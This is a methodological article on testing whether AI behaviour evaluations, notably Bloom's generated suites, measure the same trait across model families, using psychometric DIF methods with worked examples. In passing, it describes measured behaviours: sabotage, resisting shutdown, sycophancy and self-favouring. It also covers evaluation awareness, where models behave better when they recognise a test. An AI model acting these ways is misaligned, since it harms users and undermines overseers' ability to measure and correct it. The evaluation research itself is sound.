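# Differential item functioning and measurement invariance across AI models tested on one generated suite

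## What it means for one test to measure the same thing in different AI models

A test has measurement invariance when test-takers with the same level of the attribute it measures have the same chance of giving each response, whatever group they come from. When a single question breaks this rule, psychometricians (researchers who study tests and scales) call this differential item functioning, or DIF. They developed both ideas for people, largely to find out whether exams worked the same way for men and women, or for Black and White students. Researchers now also test AI language models, often with questions written by another language model. Ranking the models by their scores assumes that the questions work the same way for all of them.

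Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, generates and runs such a test from a researcher's description of one behavior and, optionally, example transcripts. It works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). In the understanding stage, a language model works out from the description what the behavior is, how it might arise and why it matters. In the ideation stage, it writes scenarios meant to elicit the behavior, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation). In the rollout stage, a model plays the user in each scenario and simulates the results of any tools called by the target (the model under test), until the behavior appears or the turns run out. In the judgment stage, a judge model reads each transcript and scores the presence of the behavior from 1 to 10, and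 another model summarizes the whole suite.

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models, all at or near the frontier in late 2025, on four behaviors. Delusional sycophancy means going along with a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. Instructed long-horizon sabotage means following instructions to carry out a hidden malicious task during a long, otherwise ordinary job. Self-preservation means resisting shutdown or replacement, and self-preferential bias means a model favoring itself when it should judge neutrally. For each model and behavior, they generated three suites of 100 rollouts, 19,200 rollouts in total, using Claude Opus 4.1 for every stage. Their main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that the judge scored at least 7 out of 10.

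Anthropic's published rates for delusional sycophancy range from 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.02 for Kimi K2 Thinking to 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A gap that wide is hard to attribute to a quirk of the scenarios. Other gaps are much narrower, such as the one on self-preferential bias, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.43 and most of the GPT models scored between 0.53 and 0.61. The meaning of a rate matters a good deal when the gap is this small. The higher rate indicates more of the behavior only if the scenarios put equal pressure on both models to show it, the judge applies the same standard to both, and no other difference between the models accounts for the gap.

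Bloom's checks only partly address this. Rates varied little when Gupta and colleagues generated a fresh suite from the same configuration, but a repeatable test can still consistently favor one developer's models. They also used system prompts to make a Claude model behave oddly in ten different ways, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the unaltered one in nine of the ten cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the unaltered model promoted itself about as much. This is good evidence that Bloom detects the behaviors. But the comparison is between two versions of one model, so it provides little evidence about whether a rate of 0.5 means the same thing for Claude and for Grok.

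By default, Bloom writes new scenarios on each run and adapts each conversation to the target's replies, so two targets may not face the same questions. In the self-preference test the questions must differ, because one of the options has to be tied to the target itself. For exact comparisons, Bloom has a static mode that gives every target the same single-turn prompts, word for word. The methods for finding DIF are easiest to understand in that setting, where many models answer one fixed set of questions.

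### Items, respondents and traits

In psychometrics, an item is one scenario, prompt or question, together with the rule that scores the response. The respondent is the test taker, here the target model. The construct is the attribute that the test is meant to measure, such as delusional sycophancy. Researchers cannot observe a construct directly, so they estimate each respondent's position on it from the responses. This position is called the latent trait and written θ (theta). On a behavioral test, a higher θ means a stronger tendency to show the behavior.

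A standard way to connect the trait with a response is the two-parameter logistic model:

P(Y=1) = 1/(1+exp(-a(θ-b)))

*Y* = 1 means the respondent gave the positive response, which in Bloom's case would be a rollout scored 7 or higher. The location *b* is the trait level θ at which this happens half the time. On an exam, *b* is the difficulty of the question. In a sycophancy suite, the higher a scenario's *b*, the more sycophantic a model must be to give in half the time. The discrimination *a* is how sharply the response depends on the trait. David Thissen's *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis* describes it as a regression coefficient: each extra unit of θ adds *a* to the log odds of a positive response.

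It may seem odd to give a computer program a probability of responding. But language models usually pick their words partly at random, and the same scenario can end differently on the next run. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores hardly moved for the scenarios that nearly always or nearly never brought the behavior out, and moved a lot for those in between. The logistic model leads one to expect this, since the outcome is least certain when θ lies close to b. (It is weak evidence for the model all the same, because any score with a floor and a ceiling would tend to show the same pattern.)

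### Impact and DIF

Now let the respondents come from two groups, say the model families of two developers. An item is invariant if

P(Y | θ, group) = P(Y | θ)

Invariance means that once a researcher knows a model's θ, learning who built it does not improve the prediction of its response. Under the two-parameter model, this requires the item to have the same a and b in both families. It does not require the families to have equal rates.

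Suppose an item has a=1 and b=0 in both families, and that the models of family A sit at θ=0.5 and those of family B at θ=-0.5. The formula gives rates of 62% and 38%. This gap reflects a real difference between the groups in the trait, which psychometricians call *impact*. Now suppose both families sit at θ=0, but b is 0 for family A and 1 for family B, perhaps because the scenario uses a phrasing that B's developer trained against. The rates are now 50% and 27%. The gap is nearly as large as before, but it is DIF, because the two families do not differ in the trait. Dorans and Holland (1992) start from the same distinction in *DIF Detection and Description*, their account of the methods used at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American testing organization, and draw from it the need to "compare the comparable".

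One item's rates can't distinguish the two cases, because only the difference θ-b enters the formula. The rate is 27% whether a family's trait is one unit lower or the item's b is one unit higher for that family. The other items can help separate the two explanations. If family B falls behind on this scenario but not on the rest, the scenario is the likely cause. If all the items were shifted against B by the same amount, no comparison inside the test could reveal it. Briggs calls this limit the fundamental problem of the method in *Differential Item Functioning*, an online textbook chapter written with the coding agent Claude Code.

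Of two test items, the one with the larger raw gap between groups can be the one without detectable DIF. Briggs analyzes a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On one item, 36% of the males and 30% of the females answered correctly, but there was no statistically detectable gap among students with similar total scores. On another, the raw gap was only three percentage points, in favor of the females, but matching students by total score widened it enough to count as moderate DIF under ETS rules.

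DIF also comes in two forms, both visible in the formula. The table gives the chance of a positive response at three trait levels for family A and two versions of family B.

| Trait level θ | Family A (a=1, b=0) | Family B, location shifted (a=1, b=1) | Family B, flatter curve (a=0.4, b=0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 27% | 12% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 60% |

When only the location differs, models in family B show the behavior less often than equally inclined models in family A at every trait level. This is uniform DIF. When the discrimination differs, the curves cross, so family B shows the behavior more often than family A at θ=-1 and less often at θ=1. This is non-uniform DIF, which is harder to notice. If the models in both families were spread evenly around zero, the two families would have the same overall rate on this item, even though almost every pair of equally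 inclined models, one from each family, would show the behavior at different rates.

*Three Generations of DIF Analyses* (Zumbo, 2007) describes a long-standing explanation for DIF. An item often draws on a second attribute besides the intended one, and groups that are equal on the intended attribute may differ on the other. For example, a mathematics word problem also requires reading skill. Bloom's sabotage test is open to this problem because it measures a model's ability and willingness together. Gupta and colleagues tell the target explicitly what its malicious side task is and run the test over 15 turns. A model that refuses will score low, and so will a model that would comply but loses track during a long task with tools.

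A second candidate is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is under test. Only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 showed it repeatedly across the four benchmarks. When Gupta and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 for self-preference, rollouts with more awareness showed less of the behavior, and the elicitation rate rose slightly after they removed rollouts that showed awareness, were unrealistic or were otherwise invalid. So a scenario that looks staged could lower the rates for one developer's newest models and leave most others unchanged. The effect was small and comes from one model and one behavior, but such an effect would appear as DIF if some scenarios looked more staged than others.

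### Two routes to one idea

Two groups of researchers arrived at this notion of invariance separately, and Thissen traces both histories. The older one belongs to factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many tests by a few underlying factors. A test's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. In 1935 Louis Thurstone wrote that a sound method should give a test the same loadings when a researcher moves it from one battery of tests to another. He cared much less about invariance across populations, and wrote in 1947 that one could not expect loadings to stay the same from one population to another.

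That question became prominent later. In 1971 Karl Jöreskog showed how to fit a factor model to several groups at once and test which of its parameters were equal across them. In 1974 Sörbom added the groups' averages on the factors. He could then separate how far the groups differ on the factors (impact) from differences in how the measurements relate to the factors in each group (DIF).

Researchers in item response theory, the family of models that includes the logistic formula, came to this question by studying whether exams were fair. In 1973 Angoff and Ford plotted how Black and White students had done on each question of the SAT, the American college admission test, and treated questions far from the general trend as probably biased. Frederic Lord objected in 1977 that the percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of difficulty, even after their statistical transformation. He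 instead compared the logistic model's item parameters between the groups, and in his first pass 46 of 85 questions differed significantly. By 1980 his rule was that an item is biased if its response curve differs between two groups, and that it should be removed if the bias is substantial.

William Meredith united the two traditions in 1993 under the name "measurement invariance". His definition is the equation above in more general notation. He took it from a 1989 paper by Mellenbergh, which used it to define an unbiased item. Thissen concludes that the traditions differ in purpose and procedure but share the same underlying idea. Factor analysts test one kind of parameter at a time across all the items and report how strict a level of invariance the whole instrument reaches. Item response theorists examine items individually, expect some to fail, and try to build a test that still works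 despite those failures.

### Reading a flagged item

Lord called such an item "biased". Researchers dropped that word partly, as Zumbo recounts, because the debate over test bias had become so political, and partly because the newer term, DIF, separates a statistical result from its explanation. DIF means that respondents from two groups answer an item differently even though they are at the same level of the measured trait. Deciding whether the item is unfair or badly written requires examining its content, and often that does not settle the question. Zumbo quotes William Angoff's remark that test developers at ETS kept finding large DIF in "perfectly reasonable items" and could not explain it, however much they thought about it. Briggs treats DIF as necessary but not sufficient for item bias, since the second attribute that an item draws on may legitimately belong to the construct being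 measured.

DIF can arise because a test measures two things, as in a case that Thissen retells. Clinical interviewers rated adolescents and adults on the nine diagnostic criteria for borderline personality disorder, and all nine showed DIF. Adults received higher ratings more often on four criteria, including emptiness and fear of abandonment, while adolescents scored higher on the other five, including impulsivity and uncontrolled anger. The better explanation was that the disorder has two strands, one that tends to grow between adolescence and adulthood and one that tends to fade, so there was no faulty item to remove. A sycophancy suite could split in the same way if one developer trained its models against praising bad work and another trained against humoring delusions. Every scenario might be sound, and the researcher would learn from the DIF that "sycophancy" covered two tendencies.

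## Testing a single item by comparing matched models

To test a scenario for DIF, a researcher must match models from two families on the trait. In practice, the researcher matches them on a substitute, usually the total score on the suite. The simplest common procedure sorts the models into score bands and counts each family's responses within each band. Logistic regression fits a curve across the scores instead of using bands. Tests from item response theory fit a full measurement model to both families and compare the item's parameters between them.

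### Counting within score bands

Mantel and Haenszel published their method in 1959 for studies of disease. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discussed how to use it on test items. The researcher first sorts the models into bands by score, and treats the models within a band as equally inclined to the behavior. In each band, let A₁ be the number of models from family A that showed the behavior on the scenario and A₀ the number that did not. B₁ and B₀ are the same counts for family B, and N is the number of models in the band. The odds for family A are A₁/A₀, and dividing them by the odds for family B gives the band's odds ratio. The Mantel-Haenszel estimate pools the bands into one common odds ratio:

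α = Σ(A₁B₀/N) / Σ(A₀B₁/N)

If the item works the same way in both families, α should be close to 1. An α of 2 means the odds of showing the behavior are twice as high for models in family A as for matched models in family B.

ETS converts α to its own difficulty scale, called delta:

D = -2.35 ln α

A negative delta on an exam means the question was harder for the second group. On a behavioral suite, it means family B showed the behavior less often than matched models from family A. *An Illustration of a Mantel-Haenszel Procedure to Flag Misbehaving Common Items* (Michaelides, 2008) describes how ETS classifies DIF by delta. DIF is negligible (category A) if delta is smaller than 1.0 in absolute value or does not differ significantly from zero. It is large (category C) if delta is at least 1.5 in absolute value and significantly greater than 1.0 in absolute value. All other DIF is moderate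 (category B). The two thresholds correspond to odds ratios of about 1.5 and 1.9.

The significance test compares the number of positive responses in family A with the number E that one would expect if family made no difference within a band:

χ² = (|ΣA₁ - ΣE| - 0.5)² / ΣV

E is family A's share of the models in the band times the number of positive responses in the band. V is the variance of A₁, which equals N_A·N_B·N₁·N₀ / (N²(N-1)), where N_A and N_B count the models from each family and N₁ and N₀ count the models that did and did not show the behavior. The 0.5 is a continuity correction, used because counts are whole numbers while the chi-square curve is smooth. It makes the test a little more cautious.

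### An example with 48 models

Suppose a researcher runs a sycophancy suite on 48 models, 24 from each of two families, and groups them by total score into three bands, with eight models per family in each band. The results on one scenario are as follows.

| Score band | Family A | Family B | A₁B₀ | A₀B₁ | E | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 14 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 25 | 9 | 4.0 | 1.07 |
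| High | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 21 | 5 | 6.0 | 0.80 |
| Sum | 14 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 60 | 20 | 11.5 | 2.52 |

Every band holds 16 models, so N cancels and the common odds ratio is 60/20 = 3.0. Delta is -2.35 ln 3 = -2.58, far beyond the size ETS requires for a large effect. But family A gave 14 positive responses against an expected 11.5. The chi-square is only (2.5 - 0.5)²/2.52 = 1.59, with a p-value of about 0.21, so a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the scenario worked identically in both families. Since delta does not differ significantly from zero, the ETS rule classes the item as negligible.

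Calling this result "negligible" is misleading. Michaelides's formula gives a standard error of 1.62 for delta. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to about 11.6, so the data are compatible with both no DIF and a very large amount of it. Michaelides analyzed an arts test taken by about 1,300 fourth graders per form. One question had a delta of 1.32, half the delta in the example, but it counted as moderate DIF because its standard error was only 0.21.

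The category depends heavily on the number of models. If the proportions stayed the same, the scenario would move from negligible to moderate with 96 models. It would become large with between 140 and 200, depending on whether the researcher uses a one-sided or two-sided test for exceeding 1.0. The published Bloom results cover only 16 models across all developers.

DIF is also easy to miss with human test-takers. *DIF detection*, a short note on a 1989 comparison by Schulz and colleagues, reports that Mantel-Haenszel detected differences between male and female groups of 1,000 people each, but not when the groups were reduced to 100. A method based on the Rasch model, a logistic model in which all items have the same discrimination, still detected them. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for category C often misses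 DIF even in large samples. So if a researcher applies the ETS rule to a few dozen models and it flags nothing, that is very little evidence that DIF is absent. The delta and its confidence interval are more informative than the category letter.

Mantel-Haenszel can also miss DIF however large the pool of models is, because it summarizes the item in one number and DIF in opposite directions can cancel. For the earlier pair of crossing curves (a=1 in family A, a=0.4 in family B, b=0 in both), the odds ratio is 0.55 at θ=-1 and 1.82 at θ=1. With equal numbers of models at both levels, the common odds ratio is exactly 1, even though the item works differently in the two families at both levels.

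Allen and Donoghue (1992), in *"Thin" Versus "Thick" in the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure for Detecting DIF*, compared thin matching, which keeps every score level separate, with thick matching, which pools several levels. If 48 models take a suite of 300 scenarios, hardly any two will have the same total, so the researcher has to use thick matching. But the models of one family may sit near the top of a wide band and those of the other near the bottom, so part of the real difference in the trait (impact) looks like DIF. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave very few models in each, and Michaelides advises caution with such small tables.

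Even with perfect score bands, an invariant item can show some DIF. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* (Zwick, 1989) starts from Holland and Thayer's result that, under the Rasch model, an item with identical response curves in both groups has a common odds ratio of 1. This is no longer guaranteed when items differ in discrimination, because models from two families with the same total score can then have different average trait levels.

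### Logistic regression

Logistic regression uses the score itself instead of bands. For each item, the researcher fits

ln(P/(1-P)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S×G)

where P is the probability of showing the behavior, S is the matching score, and G is 0 for family A and 1 for family B. The coefficient β₂ captures uniform DIF, and the interaction β₃ captures non-uniform DIF.

The researcher fits the equation three times, first with the score alone, then with the group term added, and then with the interaction as well. Each fit has a log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed responses are under that version of the equation. If the added term has no true effect, twice the gain in log-likelihood from one version to the next follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

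If S is the trait θ itself, the coefficients show the two kinds of DIF directly. When family A has a=1 and b=0, its log odds are θ. If family B's location is one unit higher, its log odds are θ-1, so β₂=-1 and β₃=0. If family B instead has the flatter curve with a=0.4, its log odds are 0.4θ, so β₂=0 and β₃=-0.6. Mantel-Haenszel gave an odds ratio of 1 in that case, but the regression captures the difference in slope with β₃.

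Researchers usually want an effect size as well as a p-value, and a common choice is based on McFadden's pseudo-R². This equals one minus the ratio of the fitted equation's log-likelihood to that of an equation with no predictors. The size of the DIF is the increase in pseudo-R² when the group terms are added to the equation. Researchers use different thresholds for how large an increase matters, such as 0.02 and 0.035.

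The regression result is also inconclusive in the 48-model example. With the bands coded as -1, 0 and 1, the regression again estimates an odds ratio of 3.0 between the families. Adding the group term raises the pseudo-R² by about 0.04, which exceeds even the stricter threshold, but the p-value is about 0.10. This is lower than the Mantel-Haenszel p-value mostly because the regression has no continuity correction. The interaction is even harder to estimate because it depends on the difference between two slopes.

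The matching score can also cause errors. The total score is a noisy measure of the trait, so if the families differ in the trait, matching on the score removes only part of that difference, and β₂ absorbs some of the rest. *lordif* (Choi, Gibbons and Crane, 2011) describes a program that instead uses a trait estimate from an item response model. After the program flags items, it re-estimates the trait with separate parameters for those items in each group, then repeats the analysis.

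The ordinary fit fails when no model in one family shows the behavior on a scenario, because the estimate of β₂ diverges to minus infinity if that family is B, or to plus infinity if it is A. This is rare on exams but may be common in a safety suite, since some models have elicitation rates close to zero, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on delusional sycophancy.

### Comparing item parameters

Frederic Lord's approach in the 1970s was to compare an item's logistic parameters between groups directly. The likelihood-ratio test does this by fitting the item response model to both families twice. In the constrained fit, the item has one discrimination a and one location b for everybody. In the free fit, each family gets its own a and b for that item, while other items that the researcher assumes to be free of DIF (anchor items) keep the families on one scale. The test statistic is

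G² = 2(ln L_free - ln L_constrained)

which follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom if the item has no DIF. An online guide from Columbia University's school of public health describes the same comparison of fit between a model with equal discriminations and thresholds and a model that lets them differ. By freeing only b, the researcher can then check whether a shift in location is enough to explain the result.

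The Wald test needs only the free fit. It divides the difference between the estimates by its standard error. For the location alone this is

z = (b_B - b_A) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

and a version with two degrees of freedom tests a and b together. The Wald test is convenient for long suites, because the likelihood-ratio test requires a new fit for each item. With few models, however, it depends on standard errors that may themselves be poor.

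Both tests can detect uniform and non-uniform DIF without treating the total score as the trait, but they rely on the item response model being correct. Even the least sycophantic AI models may be scored as sycophantic on some scenarios, for example because the judge misreads a polite refusal. The two-parameter curve cannot represent this because it falls to zero at low trait levels. If one family has more models at the low end of the scale, the poor fit can look like DIF.

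They also need plenty of data, even under generous assumptions. Suppose the researcher knew every model's θ exactly and knew that a=1 in both families. Each family has 24 models, spread evenly over θ=-1, 0 and 1, and the true location is 0 for family A and 1 for family B. The standard errors of the two locations are then about 0.44 and 0.48, and the expected z is about 1.5, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. The test would detect this DIF roughly one time in three. The chance would be lower in a real analysis, where the researcher must also estimate θ and a.

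### Testing hundreds of items

A generated suite may have hundreds of scenarios, each tested separately for DIF. At the usual 5% significance level, a researcher who tests 300 scenarios with no DIF should expect about 15 false flags. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing company ACT, found in simulations that Mantel-Haenszel produced false flags at about the expected rate. If only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of those flags could therefore be errors. Stricter thresholds remove some of these errors but also miss some real DIF.

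The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 300 scenarios and a level of 0.05, each scenario would need a p-value below 0.00017. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank times 0.05/300. It then finds the largest p-value that passes and flags that scenario and every scenario with a smaller p-value. When the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false flags among all flags at or below 5%.

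These corrections assume that the individual p-values are accurate, but the true rate of false flags can differ from the nominal 5%. Kim, in *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning*, lists test length, sample size and differences between the group means among the factors that affect this rate. Chi-square approximations are least reliable in small samples, and samples of AI models are small.

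Researchers can avoid some of this by simulating the cutoff. They fit an item response model without DIF to the real responses, then use it to generate artificial responses for the same AI models, with the same family labels. Any DIF that the procedure finds in the artificial data must be due to chance. Many repetitions show how large the statistic gets by chance for each item, so researchers can flag only values beyond, say, the 95th percentile. To control false flags across the whole suite, they record the largest statistic from each artificial dataset and use the 95th percentile of those maxima as the cutoff. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, uses 5,000 such simulations. Health researchers do the same with questionnaires. For example, *Interview Administration of PROMIS Depression and Anxiety Short Forms* sets its cutoff for pseudo-R²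 from 500 simulated datasets.

Under a rough normal approximation, the cutoff for the pool of 48 would be an odds ratio somewhere between 3 and 4 for a single scenario chosen in advance, and above 10 for the largest odds ratio among 300 scenarios. A screen this strict on a pool this small would find only very large failures of invariance.

Simulated cutoffs also depend on the assumptions of the statistical model used to generate them. The simulation normally draws each AI model's responses independently, given its trait level. Real models that share a base model or training data may also share quirks, which would make chance differences between families larger than the simulated ones.

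### Chatbots and students on the same exams

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with human test-takers in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They believe this is the first use of DIF analysis on chatbot answers. They used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people had taken. They uploaded each test as a PDF to GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each of the six chatbots took each test 20 times, and the analysis treated each test's 120 answer sheets as 120 respondents.

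The study matched humans and chatbots by their scores on the remaining questions, dropped people whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range, and kept the two groups at a ratio of one to ten. Mantel-Haenszel, with up to four score bands, flagged 29 of the 40 entrance exam questions and 17 of the 22 chemistry questions. Logistic regression flagged ten questions on each test, all of which Mantel-Haenszel had also flagged.

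Two chemistry experts then examined the questions flagged by the regression. The chatbots did better than matched students on questions about rules and definitions. On one question, which followed a solution through several changes of concentration, the chatbots' raw success rate was 92%, against 43% for the students. The chatbots did worse on questions that required reading diagrams, picking up an implicit condition in the wording, or carrying a result through several steps. On one question with a diagram, the raw rates were 48% for the chatbots and 92% for the students. These explanations are plausible, but the experts already knew the direction of each difference and did not examine unflagged questions for comparison.

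Mantel-Haenszel and the regression disagree about which side has the advantage on all 20 questions that both flagged. These include the question about solutions, which the Mantel-Haenszel results list as a chatbot disadvantage despite the 49-point gap in the chatbots' favor. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the disagreement as a sign that some flags may be statistical artifacts. A swapped label in the Mantel-Haenszel analysis is a likelier explanation, and the raw rates fit the regression's labels.

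To measure false flags, they replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen humans and reran both methods, repeating this 50 times for each test. Because these humans were chosen at random, any DIF flagged between them and the other humans is an error. They concluded that Mantel-Haenszel was too noisy to use alone and recommended logistic regression, restricted to questions that correlate at least 0.2 with the rest of the test.

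Mantel-Haenszel did better in their counts than this suggests. It produced 67 false flags in 2,000 tests of entrance exam questions (3.4%) and 28 in 1,100 tests of chemistry questions (2.5%), both below the 5% that its significance level allows. The regression produced none on the entrance exam, but its rate on the chemistry test was about 3%, no better than Mantel-Haenszel's.

Most of the regression's false flags came from three very easy chemistry questions, each with a low correlation with the rest of the test. Six chemistry questions had student success rates above 90%. The regression falsely flagged each of these at least twice, and it falsely flagged only one other question. This matters for behavioral suites, where many scenarios may be at the opposite extreme and almost never bring out the behavior.

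The placebo runs don't address a bigger problem, which is that the 120 chatbot answer sheets came from only six models, whereas each placebo sheet came from a different person. If GPT-4o misreads a diagram, it may well misread it in most of its 20 runs, yet the test counts each run as separate evidence. Repeated runs give a more precise measure of how a particular model behaves, but the study still has only six models, so its p-values for claims about chatbots in general are probably too small.

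### One benchmark in several languages

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested far more models. They gave 102 models the 250 grade-school mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models a set of 400 multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. All the models were open-weight and had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

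The groups in this study are language versions of the questions, and the same models answered the English and the Swahili versions. A question shows DIF here if it becomes easier or harder in translation than the overall change of language would explain. The study does not show whether any question works differently across model families, such as Llama and Qwen.

Dhar and colleagues fitted a Rasch model separately in each language (and, for MMLU, in each of six subject areas). To put English and another language on one scale, they anchored on the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. For every other question, they tested the remaining shift in b against a standard error, which amounts to a Wald test. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%.

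On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions showed significant DIF relative to English, ranging from 34% to 63% across the ten other languages. For MMLU, the average was 31.8%. The mean shift in difficulty across all tested questions, flagged or not, was 1.14 units of b for MGSM and 1.50 for MMLU. Among flagged questions, the shift changed the probability of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the question's difficulty.

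The percentages exclude the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues had picked for their stability. On MGSM they tested 187 of the 250 questions, so the flagged ones make up about 36% of the whole benchmark. Swahili, at 69%, raises the MMLU average considerably, while the other five languages average 24%.

The ranking of MMLU questions by difficulty agreed better across languages in science and medicine than in the other subjects. Dhar and colleagues attribute this to facts and reasoning that survive translation. That leaves unexplained why the STEM questions had the highest rate of DIF of any subject area, at 45%, and the humanities had the lowest, at 24%.

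A pool of about 100 models is evidently large enough to detect shifts of one unit in b, which a pool of 24 per group would usually miss. The researchers looked for DIF only in difficulty. They could find no stable anchors for discrimination because the rankings of questions by discrimination agreed so poorly across languages (0.19 on MGSM, against 0.54 for difficulty, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They also judged the pool too small to test individual questions for differences in guessing.

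## Choosing what to match models on

The scenarios that a researcher matches models on may have DIF too, and testing them requires matching on still other scenarios, so the researcher eventually has to rely on an assumption. Different assumptions can lead the researcher to flag different scenarios, and even reach different conclusions about which model family is more sycophantic.

### Why the responses alone cannot separate impact from DIF

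If every scenario's location is 1.0 higher in family B, the responses look exactly as they would if the traits of all B's models were 1.0 lower. Testing more models would not distinguish these cases, because adding the same constant to all of B's traits and locations leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, note that this is the only ambiguity when there are three or more items, the groups are large, and DIF affects locations but not discriminations.

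Some plausible causes of DIF would affect a whole safety suite. If one developer's models recognized every scenario as a test and behaved better throughout, their scores would look like those of models with less of the trait. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need evidence from outside the suite, such as how often the models show the behavior in ordinary use.

When only some scenarios are affected, a researcher can tell from the responses that something differs, but not which scenarios are responsible. For example, a suite might have three scenarios, each with a=1, whose locations are 0, 0 and 1.5 higher in family B. The table shows what a researcher would conclude with different anchor items.

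| | Scenarios 1 and 2 as anchors | Scenario 3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Family B's trait relative to A | 0 | -1.5 |
| Shift in location, scenario 1 | 0 | -1.5 |
| Shift in location, scenario 2 | 0 | -1.5 |
| Shift in location, scenario 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Both columns predict the same responses. In one, the families are equally sycophantic and the third scenario has DIF. In the other, family B is much less sycophantic, and the first two scenarios have DIF because they bring out the behavior too easily in B's models. The responses determine only the differences between items. Here, scenario 3's location shifted by 1.5 more than the other two.

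Preferring the first column because it needs DIF in only one scenario, as most people would, means assuming that DIF is rare. We cannot confirm this from the data. *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews the available methods and compares what each assumes about the pattern of DIF.

### The assumption behind the total score

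Matching on the total score is still a choice of anchors, because it treats all the other items as anchors. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the statistics of testing, points out that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure implicitly assumes that the rest of the items are free of DIF.

Matching models on total score distorts DIF estimates when some of the scenarios in the total have DIF themselves. Suppose a suite has ten scenarios with a=1, and four of them have locations 1.0 higher in family B than in family A. A model in family B then needs a trait about 0.4 higher to reach the same total as a model in family A. Among models with equal totals, B's models therefore show the behavior more often than A's on the six unshifted scenarios, as if those locations were about 0.4 lower in B. The four shifted scenarios appear to have moved by only about 0.6. On the ETS scale, the unshifted scenarios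 have a delta of about 0.94, just under the threshold for moderate DIF. The shifted ones drop from about 2.35 to 1.41 in absolute value, which counts as moderate instead of large.

Purification is meant to correct this. The researcher tests every item, removes the flagged ones from the matching score, tests every item again with the new score, and repeats the process until the set of flagged items stops changing. In the example, if the pool were large enough to detect a shift of 0.6 but not one of 0.4, the researcher would flag only the four faulty scenarios in the first round. Matching on the other six would then give the right answer for all ten.

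Now suppose that six of the ten scenarios have the higher location. The four sound scenarios then appear to have shifted by 0.6 and the six faulty ones by 0.4. The researcher removes the sound scenarios, and the remaining six agree perfectly with one another. The researcher has flagged the wrong items and underestimated family B's trait by 1.0. Lyu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty*, use the same 40/60 split to show that the problem also arises outside the extreme case where every item has DIF.

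Purification has other weaknesses even when most items are sound. Several items with DIF can hide one another or make sound items look faulty, and the result can depend on the starting set and the order in which the researcher removes items. Chen and colleagues explain that the final p-values are also unreliable because the procedure uses the same responses to choose the anchors and to test the items. Researchers already use purification on AI benchmarks. For example, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses three rounds of it to look for items with little DIF between model families.

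### Methods that need no anchors in advance

Another approach treats DIF as a problem of outliers. Each item gives its own estimate of the gap between two groups, and without DIF these estimates would agree apart from sampling error. Halpin (2022), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, looks for the value around which most of them cluster and flags the items that lie too far from it. Halpin's R package *robustDIF* (2026), which handles two groups, does this with Tukey's bisquare function. An item at distance r from the center gets the weight

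w = (1-(r/k)²)² if |r| < k, and 0 otherwise

The program recalculates the center with these weights and repeats until the center stops changing. In the three-scenario example, the estimates are 0, 0 and 1.5. Their mean is 0.5, but with the cutoff k below 1.5, the robust center is 0 because the third scenario gets no weight. The method sets k so that, in large samples, it wrongly flags sound items at a chosen rate, such as 5%.

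Halpin shows theoretically that the method works reasonably well if fewer than half of the items have DIF. With small pools of models, though, it may not fully discount a scenario that has shifted. In the earlier example with 24 models per family, the difference between two estimated locations had a standard error of about 0.65, so a 5% cutoff would be about 1.3. A scenario whose location had shifted by a full unit would keep part of its weight and pull the center toward itself.

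The robust center also shows how much DIF affects the comparison between groups. *Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (Halpin, 2024) compares an estimate of impact that weights all items equally with one that gives less weight to items with DIF. In the example where four of ten scenarios had shifted by 1.0, the first estimate would put family B's trait about 0.4 below family A's, and the second would show no difference between the families if it gave those four scenarios no weight. For a researcher who only wants to rank the families, this comparison would be more useful than a list of flagged scenarios.

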